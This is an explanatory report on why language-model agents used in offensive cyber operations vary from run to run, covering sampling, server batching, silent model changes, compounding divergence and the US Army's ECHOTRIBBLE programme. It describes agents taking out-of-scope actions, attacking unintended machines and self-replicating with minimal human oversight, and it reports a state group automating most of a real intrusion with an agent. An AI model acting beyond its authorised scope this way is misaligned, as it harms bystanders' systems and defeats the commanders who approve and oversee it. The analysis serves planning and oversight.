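# Why AI agents act differently from run to run in offensive cyber operations, and what that means for planning and approval

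## What does it mean for an AI agent's cyber operation to be predictable?

An offensive cyber operation is an attempt to get into, disrupt or damage an opponent's computer system. For decades people ran these operations themselves, using programs whose every instruction a programmer had written beforehand. Since about 2023, researchers, criminals and states have been handing parts of the work to AI agents, programs that use a language model to choose each step based on the results of the last one. The same agent can take different steps and get different results when it attempts the same task twice, and on rare occasions an agent does something nobody authorised. Anyone who has to plan or approve such an operation needs to know how predictable the agent is, meaning how well they can tell in advance what it will do. Writers on weapons use the word "predictability" in more than one sense.

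### Language models, agents and runs

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and outputs a probability for every possible next piece of text, where a piece is a word or part of one. Given "The server is", a model might assign 40% to "down", 25% to "running" and small shares to thousands of other pieces. Surrounding software picks one piece, adds it to the text and feeds the longer text back in, repeating this a few hundred times to write a paragraph. The software usually picks partly by chance, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks something other than the most probable piece.

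A model on its own only produces text. It becomes an agent when someone runs it in a loop with tools, such as a web browser or a command line. The software around the model is the harness, which some engineers call a scaffold. An operator writes the tasking, which is the instruction with its target and limits. The harness gives the model the tasking and a description of the tools, and the model responds with a request to use one. The harness carries out the request and adds the result to the text, and the model uses all the text so far to produce its next request. This repeats until the model gives a final answer or the harness reaches a limit on time, money or steps. An attempt from tasking to stop is a run, and the sequence of actions in it is the run's path.

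The model generates proposed actions and the harness carries them out, so an operator can set a limit in either one. A sentence in the tasking ("leave the mail server alone") changes the model's probabilities, so the forbidden action becomes less likely but still possible. A harness rule that blocks all traffic to the mail server works whatever the model produces, but it covers only what its programmer thought to block. An action that goes beyond what the tasking permitted is called an out-of-scope action.

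### Instructions in advance and steps on the way

The US Joint Chiefs of Staff define offensive cyberspace operations in Joint Publication 3-12 as "missions intended to project power in and through cyberspace". Older versions of the definition included the phrase "by the application of force"; the Federation of American Scientists' *Offensive Cyber Operations in US Military Doctrine* dates the term's entry into the Pentagon's official dictionary to March 2013. The wording may have changed again in the December 2022 revision, which the Pentagon restricts to holders of its access cards, according to DefenseScoop's *New DOD doctrine officially outlines and defines ‘expeditionary cyberspace operations’* (2023).

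The phrase "project power" doesn't help a planner much, because planners work with effects. An effect is the change an operation is meant to cause, such as making a server unavailable for six hours. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* adds that US commanders authorise offensive cyberspace operations in the same way as operations in the physical domains. So a commander has to consider a proposed operation's target and intended effect, then approve or reject it.

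An analyst can work out what conventional malware does because its logic is fixed. The program may branch, for example by continuing only if the machine runs a certain operating system, but a programmer wrote each branch before release, and someone with the code and enough time can list them. Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026), in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, similarly describe traditional attack tools as having possible actions that can be counted and an impact limited by their configuration and choice of target.

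There is no complete list of the actions an AI agent can take. Its operator can name the tools in the harness, but one of them is normally a command line, which accepts an endless variety of commands. Happe and colleagues say that an agent draws its actions from a "non-deterministic policy", where a policy is whatever maps a situation to an action, and that its choices are hard to explain both before and after the event. They add two further kinds of indeterminacy, in the impact of these tools and in who is able to use them. They acknowledge that each kind has precedents but regard the arrival of all three together as new. The growing range of users matters less to a military commander, whose operators are trained staff, but the other two kinds bear directly on the decision to approve an operation.

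Choosing steps along the way lets an agent work through a network nobody has mapped. Happe and colleagues relay a finding by the UK's AI Security Institute that Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic announced in April 2026, completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. Just Security recounts Anthropic's November 2025 assessment that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used the company's coding agent, inside a custom scaffold, to automate 80 to 90% of a real operation against roughly thirty targets. The research agenda *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations* (2026) argues that the same agents that could speed up detection and response by planning and executing complex tasks also increase unpredictability.

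### Four notions

Much confusion about agents comes from using "predictable" to mean four different things. Suppose an operator tasks an agent with making one web server unavailable for six hours on a cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks. The operator repeats the run ten times without changing anything.

A system is nondeterministic if the same input can produce different outputs. For example, an agent given the same input twice might start the first run by listing the machines on the network and the second by reading the server's public pages. Two such runs are enough to show that the system is nondeterministic, but the operator learns little from that alone.

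Run-to-run variability is how much the paths and outcomes differ across repeated runs of the same operation. It can be tiny even in a nondeterministic system. For example, ten runs might all take a server down by the same three steps, with only the wording of the agent's notes changing. It can also be large, with the ten runs following six different routes and taking anywhere from twenty minutes to four hours.

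An agent is unreliable if it fails often, but it can still be predictable. If it gives up at the same login page in nine runs out of ten, its operators can forecast its behaviour very well.

Whether an agent is predictable depends on what its operators can foresee as well as on how it behaves. Suppose an agent takes a server down on time in all ten runs, but in two of them it also shuts off a backup machine that no one on the team had considered. If the team measures reliability by whether the server goes down on time, the agent is perfectly reliable, but it has still surprised them. Another team that had watched five hundred runs might have expected the backup machine to be shut off.

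The literature does not always distinguish failure from surprise. In *Artificial Intelligence for National Security*, Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues (2022) define predictability as the degree to which one can say what an AI system will do, whether the outcome is correct or incorrect. Wendell Wallach, an ethicist writing for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, had earlier set a stricter test in *Predictability and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*. He considers a weapon predictable if, within the task it was designed for, the anticipated behaviour occurs and yields the intended result. An agent that always stalls at the login page is predictable under the first definition but not under Wallach's. The first definition is more useful for planning, since a commander can work around an expected failure.

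### Chance and predictability

A system with no randomness can still be hard to predict. For example, one rule halves a whole number if it is even, triples it and adds one if it is odd, and repeats until it reaches 1. This takes 10 steps from 26 but 111 from 27, with the numbers climbing as high as 9,232. Few people who knew the first result would guess the second, but anyone can find it by working through the rule once, and it will be the same every time. Likewise, rehearsing deterministic software on the same input shows exactly what it will do.

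An attacker seldom has the same input twice, because the input includes the target's network. Happe and colleagues give the example of Nessus, a widely used conventional scanner that checks machines for known weaknesses. It can still have a catastrophic effect on the delicate control equipment of a power plant. The classic case is the Morris worm of 1988. Robert Morris wrote all of its logic in advance, including a rule that about one time in seven a new copy should stay on a machine even if another copy was already there. He misjudged that number. Copies piled up until machines stopped working, and within a day the worm had reached thousands of computers, roughly a tenth of the internet. The worm did make random choices, but the unexpected result came from the way a fixed rule worked on a real network.

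Conversely, a process can be random in each instance but predictable in bulk, a regularity that insurers rely on. Wallach's essay makes the general point that predictability comes in degrees and can in theory be expressed as a probability. Suppose an agent takes down the practice server in 70% of its runs, and each run is independent of the others. The outcome of the next run is uncertain, but over 100 runs the expected number of successes is 70, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.7 × 0.3), or about 4.6. In roughly 95% of such batches, the agent will succeed between 61 and 79 times.

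That sum depends on two conditions. The success rate has to stay at 70%, which it may not do when the agent leaves the cyber range for a network with different software and alert defenders. The person relying on it also has to care about the total across many runs, as a company that tests its own systems every night does. A commander who approves a single operation against a single target gets only one run, and the 70% rate gives the odds of success but not which machines the agent will touch along the way.

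### Technical and operational predictability

Arthur Holland Michel's *The Black Box, Unlocked*, published by the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) in September 2020, makes the distinction needed for this example. UNIDIR's announcement of the study, *Mystery Machines* (2020), described "significant ambiguity" about what it means for an intelligent system to be predictable. Holland Michel separates two properties that the word covers. Technical predictability is the extent to which a system performs in use as it did in testing. Operational predictability is the extent to which people can anticipate its individual actions.

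A system can work reliably and still act in ways its operators cannot predict. Holland Michel gives the example of an autonomous drone that maps a network of tunnels. The drone may work exactly as well as it did in trials, but the people who launch it cannot know its flight path because they do not know the layout of the tunnels, which is why they need the drone. Operators who send an AI agent into an opponent's computer network face the same problem, and the network can change while the agent is inside.

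A drone running deterministic software will fly the same route every time it is sent through identical tunnels under identical conditions, but a language-model agent may take different routes through identical copies of a network. The agent's operators are therefore uncertain about its path both because they have not seen the network and because the agent itself is nondeterministic. Better intelligence about the target reduces only the first kind of uncertainty.

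Technical predictability is also hard to secure. Holland Michel (2021), in *Known Unknowns*, argues that autonomous systems cannot always be expected to perform in the real world as they did in testing, and that some of their failures are both inevitable and impossible to anticipate. Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand (2021), in *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, concluded that predictability is neither static nor universally measurable, since it varies with the environment and with how well the operators understand the system. On this view, a certificate that an agent "is predictable" would be incomplete unless it named the network and the team. Spazian and colleagues also judged that systems which carry out every step of a mission alone were in all likelihood not technically feasible, militarily desirable or legally permissible. The 32-step simulated attack shows that the judgement about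 feasibility no longer holds, at least for cyber operations on a range, but it has no bearing on whether such systems are desirable or legal.

### ECHOTRIBBLE

The US Army is now trying to buy such a system. *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, October 2026) reports that Army Cyber Command, which runs the Army's defensive and offensive cyber operations, had circulated documents to possible contractors about a programme codenamed ECHOTRIBBLE. The software would "autonomously navigate infrastructures" and identify and neutralise targets. According to a question-and-answer document, the programme is "primarily focused" on offensive missions, and neutralising could include "disabling the threat completely or temporarily, deleting the threat from the target".

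Biddle calls the programme "nascent", and the public record supports this. *US Army picks a bid for ECHOTRIBBLE* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the organisers held an event in Augusta, Georgia, in June, that companies submitted 65 white papers, and that an assessment team picked one bid on 8 October without naming the company. There was no statement of work or contract yet. The June slides gave a prototype date of about 23 November, some six months after the start of work. If the prototype still takes six months and the work starts with the contract, spring 2027 is more likely.

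The requirements are still ambitious. According to the event page, which Stanciuc quotes, the tool "must operate with minimal human oversight" and be able to work in air-gapped systems, which have no connection to outside networks. An agent inside such a system may be unable to report back or receive an order to stop, so the approval before launch may be the last decision a human makes. One slide shows the software landing on a laptop, finding other devices on the same network, and making copies of itself for an iPad, an Apple desktop and a Windows PC. The number of devices it would enter in a real operation depends on what it finds.

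"Autonomously navigate" does not specify how much of the route a language model would choose, since a worm with fixed logic also navigates without an operator. If a model does choose the route, tests on a range could give the Army a good estimate of how often the software reaches its target but a much poorer idea of how it gets there. An expert whom Stanciuc quotes has the same worry: "The target may well be hit. But what path will it take?" David Krueger, a professor of machine learning at the University of Montreal, told Biddle that giving autonomous systems a mandate to neutralise threats is "incredibly dangerous", and cited cases of AI systems attacking machines that were not their intended targets. Krueger founded an organisation that campaigns for a moratorium on AI development, so his alarm is unsurprising, but the concern about unintended targets does not depend on supporting a moratorium.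 Biddle asked Army Cyber Command how it would prevent the software from causing accidental damage, but it did not respond, according to Bot Mutiny's *Army Cyber Command Plans ECHOTRIBBLE Autonomous AI Agents to "Neutralize" Targets* (2026), a blog's summary of the article.

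## Why does the same model respond differently to the same input?

Some of the variation in an agent's behaviour comes from the model and the servers that run it, before the agent touches the target's network. Software picks the model's words partly by chance. The arithmetic behind each pick can change with how busy the server is, and the company that runs the server can alter the model without telling its users. An operator can reduce the randomness with some models, but cannot control how busy a shared server is.

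### Sampling and temperature

Engineers call the pieces of text that a model works with tokens. Before each pick, the model calculates a score for every token in its vocabulary, which typically holds tens or hundreds of thousands of them. A formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If zᵢ is the score of token i and T is the temperature, the probability of token i is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

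where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The exponential makes every term positive, and dividing by the total makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose an agent on a cyber range is choosing its first action from three candidates. Listing the machines on the network has a score of 2, reading the web server's public pages has a score of 1, and asking the operator for more detail has a score of 0. At a temperature of 1, the exponentials of the scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At a temperature of 0.3, dividing the scores by the temperature gives 6.67, 3.33 and 0, and the probabilities become about 0.964, 0.034 and 0.001. At a temperature of 2, the probabilities are closer together, at about 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. The ranking of the three actions is the same at all three temperatures. A real action is several tokens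 long, and *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why agents vary, explains that two runs diverge at the first token that differs.

The software picks an action by drawing a random number between 0 and 1. At a temperature of 1, a draw below 0.67 selects the list of machines, a draw between 0.67 and 0.91 selects the public pages, and a higher draw selects asking the operator a question. Two runs will therefore choose different first actions about 49% of the time at a temperature of 1, and about 7% of the time at 0.3. Even at 0.3, about one run in 800 will begin with the least likely action.

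Many services let the user cut off unlikely candidates before the draw. With a method called top-p sampling set to 0.9, the software keeps the smallest group of leading candidates whose probabilities add up to at least 0.9. In the example at a temperature of 1, the two leading actions add up to 0.91, so the question to the operator drops out and the probabilities of the other two rise to 0.73 and 0.27. This rules out an unlikely action only at that step, because the scores change with everything the agent reads and the same action may be a leading candidate ten steps later.

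Randomness enters when each word is drawn according to the model's scores. Hydari and Iqbal point out that the model itself does not choose at random among lines of reasoning; given the same text and the same arithmetic, it produces the same scores. The draws come from an algorithm that turns a starting value, called a seed, into a fixed sequence of numbers, so repeating a run with the same scores and the same seed should produce the same words. But on a commercial service, fixing the seed is often not enough. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes thousands of answers requested from OpenAI with fixed seeds, which still diverged occasionally at a small number of token positions. Something other than the draw must therefore have varied.

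### Temperature 0

The softmax formula divides by the temperature, so it can't be used at a temperature of 0. Software that accepts this setting usually skips the random draw and takes the highest-scoring token every time, a method called greedy decoding. With greedy decoding, the agent in the example would always begin by listing the machines. Cohere, which sells access to its own language models, tells users on its *Temperature* documentation page that a setting of 0 "will always yield the same output".

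Deterministic settings usually don't make a model on a shared server respond the same way every time, though many people believe they do. Atil et al. (2024) configured five models to be deterministic and ran them ten times on eight common tasks. Accuracy varied by up to 15% between runs, and none of the models gave repeatable accuracy on every task.

Operators of newer models may be unable to set the temperature. The programming site Real Python reports that Anthropic's interface rejects any value other than 1.0 on models released after Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* add that Claude Haiku 5.5, launched on 7 October 2026, can return an error if a request sets the temperature.

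Some software has discarded the temperature setting without returning an error to alert the operator. OpenRouter, a gateway that passes requests on to many companies' models, ignores temperature for Claude Opus 4.7. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a field experiment in which language models sat a graduate economics exam, requests with temperature 0 went through OpenRouter to OpenAI's reasoning models. The answers came back normally, but the setting had no effect. Two answers to the same question reached the same correct value by derivations that differed token by token. A harness can also discard the setting. Until a fix in May 2026, the agent framework Agno treated a temperature of 0 for Claude models as blank and used a default near 1.0. A log that records "temperature 0" therefore shows what the operator requested, which may differ from how the model ran.

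### Rounding and shared servers

Where the setting does work, the remaining variation comes from rounding. Computers store the numbers inside a language model with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of addition can change the result. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 1,230, 4 and 4. If it works from left to right, it rounds 1,234 to 1,230, and adding the second 4 gives 1,230 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and then rounds 1,238 to 1,240. A language model adds long lists of numbers for every token, and bfloat16, a number format that many servers use, keeps fewer than three decimal digits.

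Language models run on graphics processors (GPUs), which divide the work among many cores. Some GPU operations add up the cores' partial results in an unpredictable order, but running a trained language model does not normally require any of them. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by Horace He for the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, rejects the popular explanation that this changing order is why a model responds differently to the same input. The post points out that a GPU told to multiply the same two matrices 1,000 times gives the same result every time, down to the last bit.

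Thinking Machines Lab instead attributed the variation to the way servers group requests. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch for speed, and the size of the batch depends on how many requests are arriving. The GPU software divides up its sums according to that size. In a large batch each core can do whole sums by itself, but a small batch has too few sums to keep the cores busy, so the software may split each sum among several cores and combine the partial results. Dividing the sums differently changes the order of addition, which changes the rounding and slightly alters the tokens' scores. If two tokens are almost tied for first place, the change can swap them. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath, Ramjee and colleagues, 2026) traces the variation to the same mechanism.

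The same request can therefore get different answers depending on how busy the server is. The server is deterministic in the sense that an identical set of requests from all its users would produce identical answers, but no user can see or control what the others are sending.

To measure the effect, the lab sent Qwen3-235B, a large open model, the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, with answers of 1,000 tokens each. It got 80 distinct answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At token 103, 992 of them placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and the other 8 in "New York City". The lab then replaced the GPU routines with slower versions that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical.

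That last step is the strongest evidence, because changing the order of addition removed all of the variation. However, the experiment covered only one model and one question. The first split also revealed little about the final spread. The birthplace separated only 8 answers from the other 992, which must have split repeatedly later, since no version of the answer appeared more than 78 times.

### Later tests of the diagnosis

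Independent experiments have mostly supported the lab's account. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, ran the same texts through a small model three times: alone, alone again, and in a batch of 32. The second run alone reproduced all 32,640 token choices, but the batched run changed 62 (0.19%). In all 62, the two highest scores were less than 0.05 apart, which was true of only 4.3% of choices overall. In a comparison of number formats, batching changed more choices when rounding was coarser, with 320 changes in bfloat16, 45 in a 16-bit format that keeps three more binary digits, and none in a 32-bit format.

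They also found that the effect disappears at some combinations of input length and batch size. With 512-token inputs, no batch size they tried changed the model's scores. With 384-token inputs, batches of 8 and 16 changed the scores but a batch of 32 did not. A team that tested its system only on 512-token inputs would conclude that it always gives the same output for the same input. That conclusion would be wrong as soon as the input length changed, and an agent's input gets longer with every step.

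The effect also appears in larger models. Chu, Zhou and Zhang (*MarginGate*, 2026) tested five open models on mathematics and coding problems at temperature 0 and found that batching changed between 0.3% and 1.3% of tokens. They counted only up to the first change in each answer, because after that the model is continuing a different text, so later differences don't measure the effect of rounding. For four of the five models, the replacement token was always among the three highest-scoring candidates.

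Chu and colleagues also checked whether rounding errors build up unnoticed until they change a token. They compared the model's stored internal state for a batched request with a reference state that batching could not affect. The difference stayed flat until the first changed token and then jumped, by a factor of 41 in one part of the state of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. So the two runs diverge when a near-tie between possible next tokens is resolved differently, rather than drifting apart gradually.

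A rate of 1% per token is enough to alter many complete answers. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty fine-tuned a small model on school mathematics problems and compared its answers when prompts were run alone and in batches. Of 256 answers, averaging about 119 tokens (roughly a paragraph), 53.8% differed somewhere.

Batch size is probably the main cause on shared servers, but not the only one. Yuan, Li, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, found that changing the number or version of the GPUs also changes answers under greedy decoding, especially in reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) supports the batch-size explanation but also lists GPU routines whose result depends on which core finishes first, so the popular explanation may still hold for some software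 libraries. Hydari and Iqbal mention models that send each token to only a few of their many sub-networks, and the choice of sub-network can depend on the rest of the batch.

An agent that carries its own model and handles one request at a time would not have its requests batched with other users' requests. This could apply to software for air-gapped systems of the kind the US Army wants from ECHOTRIBBLE. Rounding would then cause much less variation, provided the hardware stayed the same, but the agent's responses would still vary if its software sampled at a temperature above 0.

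### How much variation remains at temperature 0

Setting the temperature to 0 removes most of the variation in wording. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports that when the same prompts were repeated exactly at temperature 0, about 24% of runs with GPT-4o-mini and 9% with Llama 3.1 8B gave distinct outputs. At a temperature of 0.7, almost every run did. Small changes to the prompt had a larger effect than the servers, raising the shares at temperature 0 to 57% and 27%.

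Responses that are worded differently often lead to the same result. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran the main test of *MemCode*, a system that gives a chatbot long-term memory, six times with GPT-4o-mini at temperature 0. Each run asked 1,540 questions about long conversations, and GPT-4o-mini also marked the answers against a key. Between 1,199 and 1,212 answers were correct in each run (77.86% to 78.70%), with a standard deviation of 0.35 percentage points. The researchers attribute the remaining variation to the provider's servers, borderline cases in writing memories and answers, and marking decisions that could go either way.

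This spread is small. If every question had been an independent draw with a 78% chance of success, the standard deviation would have been about 1.05 points, three times the observed value. Most questions must have gone the same way every time, but some results changed between runs and cancelled out in the totals. The observed spread would also result if about 114 of the questions, or about 7%, were coin tosses and the rest never changed. Scores vary more on small sets of questions. On the 96 open-ended questions, the number of correct answers ranged from 42 to 48.

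These were short tasks, each ending in a single answer of about 70 words, whereas an agent inside a network makes many decisions that build on one another.

Rounding also affects some decisions much more than others. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured shifts in token probabilities across several models, batch sizes and types of GPU, and found them significant for tokens with probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 but negligible for those close to 0 or 1. An agent that strongly favours one action will therefore repeat it, while an agent with two similarly likely routes may take either. This is mildly reassuring for a commander worried about rare out-of-scope actions, because rounding alone is unlikely to promote an action to which the model gives a very low probability. However, it can tip the agent onto a route where that action becomes plausible.

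### Changes behind an unchanged name

Operators who rent a model usually reach it through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. They specify the model by name, but the provider can change what that name refers to. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) lists reasons a provider might do so. It may replace its hardware or software to gain speed, or update the model after users find ways around its safeguards. It may also quietly substitute a compressed version to save money, or a lighter model when traffic is heavy.

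Chauvin and colleagues then measured how often such changes occur. Every hour for more than four months, they sent the single letter "x" to 189 endpoints (an endpoint is one model served by one provider) and recorded the probabilities of the first token of the reply. These probabilities fluctuate even between identical requests, so they compared averages over groups of requests and looked for shifts too large to be chance. They found 37 suspected changes, spread over 29 endpoints and seven of the ten providers. The rate was about 2.2 changes per endpoint per year at Fireworks, a company that hosts open models, and 0.8 at Chutes, another host.

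Some of these changes may be too slight to matter to a user, since the method could detect a single step of further training in laboratory tests. It also cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware. It works only on endpoints that reveal token probabilities, which were 23% of those the study could reach through OpenRouter. The other endpoints may change just as often, but this method cannot monitor them.

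A provider can also change a model's behaviour without modifying the model, by rewriting the system prompt, the standing instructions it places before the user's text. Chauvin and colleagues recount three incidents in 2025 in which the version of the chatbot Grok on the social network X ran with an altered system prompt. Its developer, xAI, blamed rogue employees for two and a bad update for the third.

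Default settings also change. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it raised the default "effort", which controls how much a model reasons before it responds, for all customers of its coding agent, Claude Code. On 22 June, OpenRouter began passing on an effort setting for recent Claude models that it had previously ignored, so identical requests could get different amounts of reasoning from one day to the next.

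Companies announce many of these changes, but operators have to read the announcements to learn of them. Anthropic's release notes had entries on 19 days between 1 October and 9 November 2026, many of them about billing and administration. According to the 3 November entry, text from three models already in service, including Claude Opus 4.7, carries a watermark. A text watermark is normally a hidden statistical pattern in the choice of words, so adding one affects which tokens the software picks.

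An outage can cause a switch of models in the middle of a run. When a request fails or takes too long, a harness may try again or follow a fallback path, which Hydari and Iqbal include among the sources of variation in agents. If the fallback is another company's model, the remaining steps come from a system the operator may never have rehearsed with. A model's retirement forces a permanent switch. In September, Anthropic scheduled the retirement of Claude Sonnet 4.5 for 30 November 2026 and recommended moving to Claude Sonnet 5.5. After that date, a team that had spent the summer rehearsing an agent on the older model could no longer use Anthropic's API to run the agent its statistics describe.

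## How do small differences grow into different operations?

The model chooses each action based on all the text so far, so two runs that differ in one action have different inputs from that point on. If one run begins by listing the machines on a network and another by reading a web server's public pages, the model chooses its next action based on a list of addresses in the first run and a page of ordinary text in the second. Its probabilities will differ even if the software draws the same random numbers in both runs.

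### Compounding over steps

Much of the evidence on how runs diverge comes from agents that repair software. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, had agents attempt the same 500 repairs ten times under each of twelve configurations, for a total of 60,000 runs. Pairs of runs typically diverged within the first 1% of their text. For one model, the median divergence came at the fifth token, and setting the temperature to 0 only delayed it to the 56th.

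Two runs at temperature 0 had identical reasoning for 93 tokens, then one continued "Let me search" and the other "Let me check". The first run searched a single file whose location it had assumed, inserted its new code in the wrong place and failed. The second searched a whole directory, found the right place and succeeded. Bjarnason and colleagues attribute the opposite results to the change of phrasing. A single pair can't establish that, because the runs went on to differ in many other ways, and either might have ended differently if restarted from the 94th token. The pair does illustrate how a small difference can grow, because the different phrases preceded different searches, which returned different text for the model to work from.

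Small chances of deviating at each step compound over a long run. At a temperature of 0.3, the example agent on the cyber range opened with its most probable action 96.4% of the time. If the most probable action had that same probability at every step, and the steps were independent, about 16% of 50-step runs (0.964⁵⁰) would take it every time. Over 200 steps, about one run in 1,500 would. For half of all 50-step runs to take the most probable action throughout, its probability would need to be 98.6% at each step.

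### Paths that rejoin

The 16% figure overstates how erratic the agent is, because it counts any departure as a different path. On the same assumptions, a 50-step run departs from the most likely action only 1.8 times on average. Many departures also have no lasting effect. An agent that reads the public pages first will probably list the machines next, and after two steps it has the same information as a run that did them in the opposite order.

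Tasks also limit the possible routes, since an agent has to find a file before it can edit it. *Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) examined about 7,000 runs in which 22 models attempted 108 tasks with everyday and professional software. For pairs of successful runs at the same task, Lee divided the number of tools that both runs used by the number that either used. The average was above 0.6 on 58% of tasks. Two runs score 0.6 if, for example, they share six tools and each uses two that the other does not. The measure ignores the order of the tools and what the agent did with them, so it makes runs look more alike than they were.

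Successful runs also resemble one another more than failed runs do. On one measure of consistency in customer-service tasks, *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (2026) reports 0.95 for pairs of successful runs and 0.40 for pairs of failed runs. Part of that gap may come from task difficulty, since easy tasks tend to have short paths and few failures.

Some runs do not recover after they diverge. For each task, Lee defined a common set of tools as those that more than half of the successful runs used. About 18% of calls went to a tool outside this set. After one such call, the chance that the next would also fall outside the set rose by 22.7 percentage points. The rise was larger in runs that failed (24.7 points) than in those that succeeded (20.7).

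Repeated attempts at the same task show how often a different path leads to a different result. One of the agents in the software study solved 34.4% of its tasks on a single attempt. Over five attempts, it solved 52.9% at least once and 15.5% every time. If every attempt had an independent 34.4% chance of success, the agent would have solved about 88% of tasks at least once and only 0.5% every time. Most tasks therefore had a nearly fixed result whatever path the agent took, but the agent solved about 37% on some of the five attempts and failed them on others.

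This is good news for a planner who cares only about whether the server goes down, though the detours still matter for collateral effects.

### Sensitivity to context

An agent with no randomness would still behave differently whenever its input changed, as the halving-and-tripling rule does. The tasking is the first source of such changes. Bjarnason and colleagues cite earlier work in which changes to spacing, punctuation, capital letters and the order of examples shifted models' scores substantially, although the meaning stayed the same. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) found that an agent solved more hacking exercises when the model could reword the task after each failure than when the task was repeated unchanged. The rewording drew on what had gone wrong, so the gain does not measure the effect of phrasing alone.

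Limited memory is another source of variation. A model can take in only a certain amount of text at once, called its context window, and a long run can fill it. Some harnesses then drop the oldest text or replace it with a summary. What disappears depends on how much text the tools have returned, so a machine that returns a lot of text early in the run can push out a detail that matters forty steps later. If the lost detail is a limit in the tasking ("leave the mail server alone"), the agent may take an out-of-scope action that it would have avoided at the start. Wei and colleagues noticed that the context window limited their agent when they allowed it more steps, especially where the harness had no way to trim old text. The software study used only harnesses that kept the whole record, so its figures don't include this source of variation.

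Tools can return the same information in a different form or at a different time. *CONTRACTBENCH* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) studies items that an agent receives from one system and must pass on exactly and in time, such as a temporary download link or an access token. It lists ways that ordinary software can alter these items in transit, such as cutting off a long string, inserting line breaks, or rewriting a link in an equivalent form that the receiving system rejects. Delays can also make an item unusable. In one task, an agent receives three links that expire after 10, 30 and 60 seconds, and each download takes 8 seconds. An agent that leaves the 10-second link until last reaches it after 16 seconds, when it has already expired. In a live system, a slow connection could cause a link to expire even if the agent chose the right order.

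The target network also changes between attempts, as administrators install updates and change passwords and staff switch machines on and off. An agent that rehearses on a copy of the network made on Monday and then operates on the real network on Friday reads different text from the first scan onwards.

### Targets that change under attack

The agent's own actions also change the target. Wei and colleagues call a target stateful if it retains the effects of earlier actions and the attacker cannot reset it. A login page that locks an account after several wrong passwords is stateful, as is a network that blocks an address after a suspicious request. A program file on the attacker's own computer is non-stateful because the attacker can always start again from an identical copy.

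Against a stateless target, an attacker can compensate for an erratic agent by running it many times. Happe and Cito (2025), in *On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing*, recount how the researcher Sean Heelan gave OpenAI's o3 model the same prompt, with part of the Linux operating system's code, 100 times. The model found a serious flaw in eight of the runs. At that rate, an attacker has a 95% chance of at least one success in 36 runs, but only an 8% chance if the target allows a single attempt.

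Wei and colleagues score agents accordingly, counting repeated attempts on stateless targets but only the first attempt on stateful ones. Their agent solved 58% of one set of exercises on its first attempt. With less than $36 of extra computing, they raised its score on stateless versions of the exercises by more than 40% of that baseline. They argue that an attacker facing a stateful target has to do as much of the improvement as possible elsewhere beforehand and then try once.

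An agent in a stateful target cannot return to an earlier state mid-run. This weakens the argument that paths rejoin, which works best for actions that only gather information. Two runs that read the same pages in a different order can end up in the same place, but a run that has locked an administrator's account cannot rejoin one that has not. Similarly, once defenders have noticed the agent and begun to close off parts of the network, its tools return different results for the rest of the run. A second attempt would also start against alerted defenders, so it would not repeat the first, even with the same model, tasking and random numbers.

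### The model's share of the variation

To measure how much variation comes from the model, Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, used ten simulated tools that always return the same output for the same request. Six models each attempted 19 office tasks, such as finding a contact and sending an email, ten times at a temperature of 1.0, for a total of 1,140 runs.

Yagubyan scored each pair of runs from 0 to 1 on two measures. For the sequence of tools, Yagubyan counted the changes needed to turn one run's sequence into the other's, divided by the length of the longer sequence, and subtracted the result from 1. A run that used four tools and another that skipped one of them would score 0.75. The average was 0.87, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.84 to 0.90. The second measure was the overlap in the details the agent filled in when it used each tool, such as a date, a recipient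 or a search term. The average there was 0.69 (0.64 to 0.74). So the agents usually followed the same procedure but varied in how they carried it out.

The models averaged between 1.6 and 3.3 different complete action sequences per ten runs of the same task. Yagubyan compares this with an earlier finding of 2.0 to 4.2 for agents that answered questions by searching a fixed set of articles. The revised version of that study, Mehta's *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), puts the range at 2.3 to 4.2, based on 8,000 runs of four models. The tools were stable in both studies, so both found that a model can take different paths through an unchanging environment.

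Yagubyan found that failure was associated with variation in the sequence of tools but not with variation in the details given to each tool. Models succeeded 90.2% of the time on the tasks where their sequences were most alike, and 61.2% of the time on the others. Yagubyan concludes that variation in the details is benign. That is reasonable for office work, where searches for "alice" and "Alice" find the same contact, but in an attack the details include the address of the machine the agent acts on. Two runs could use the same tools in the same order against different machines and still count as identical under the study's sequence score.

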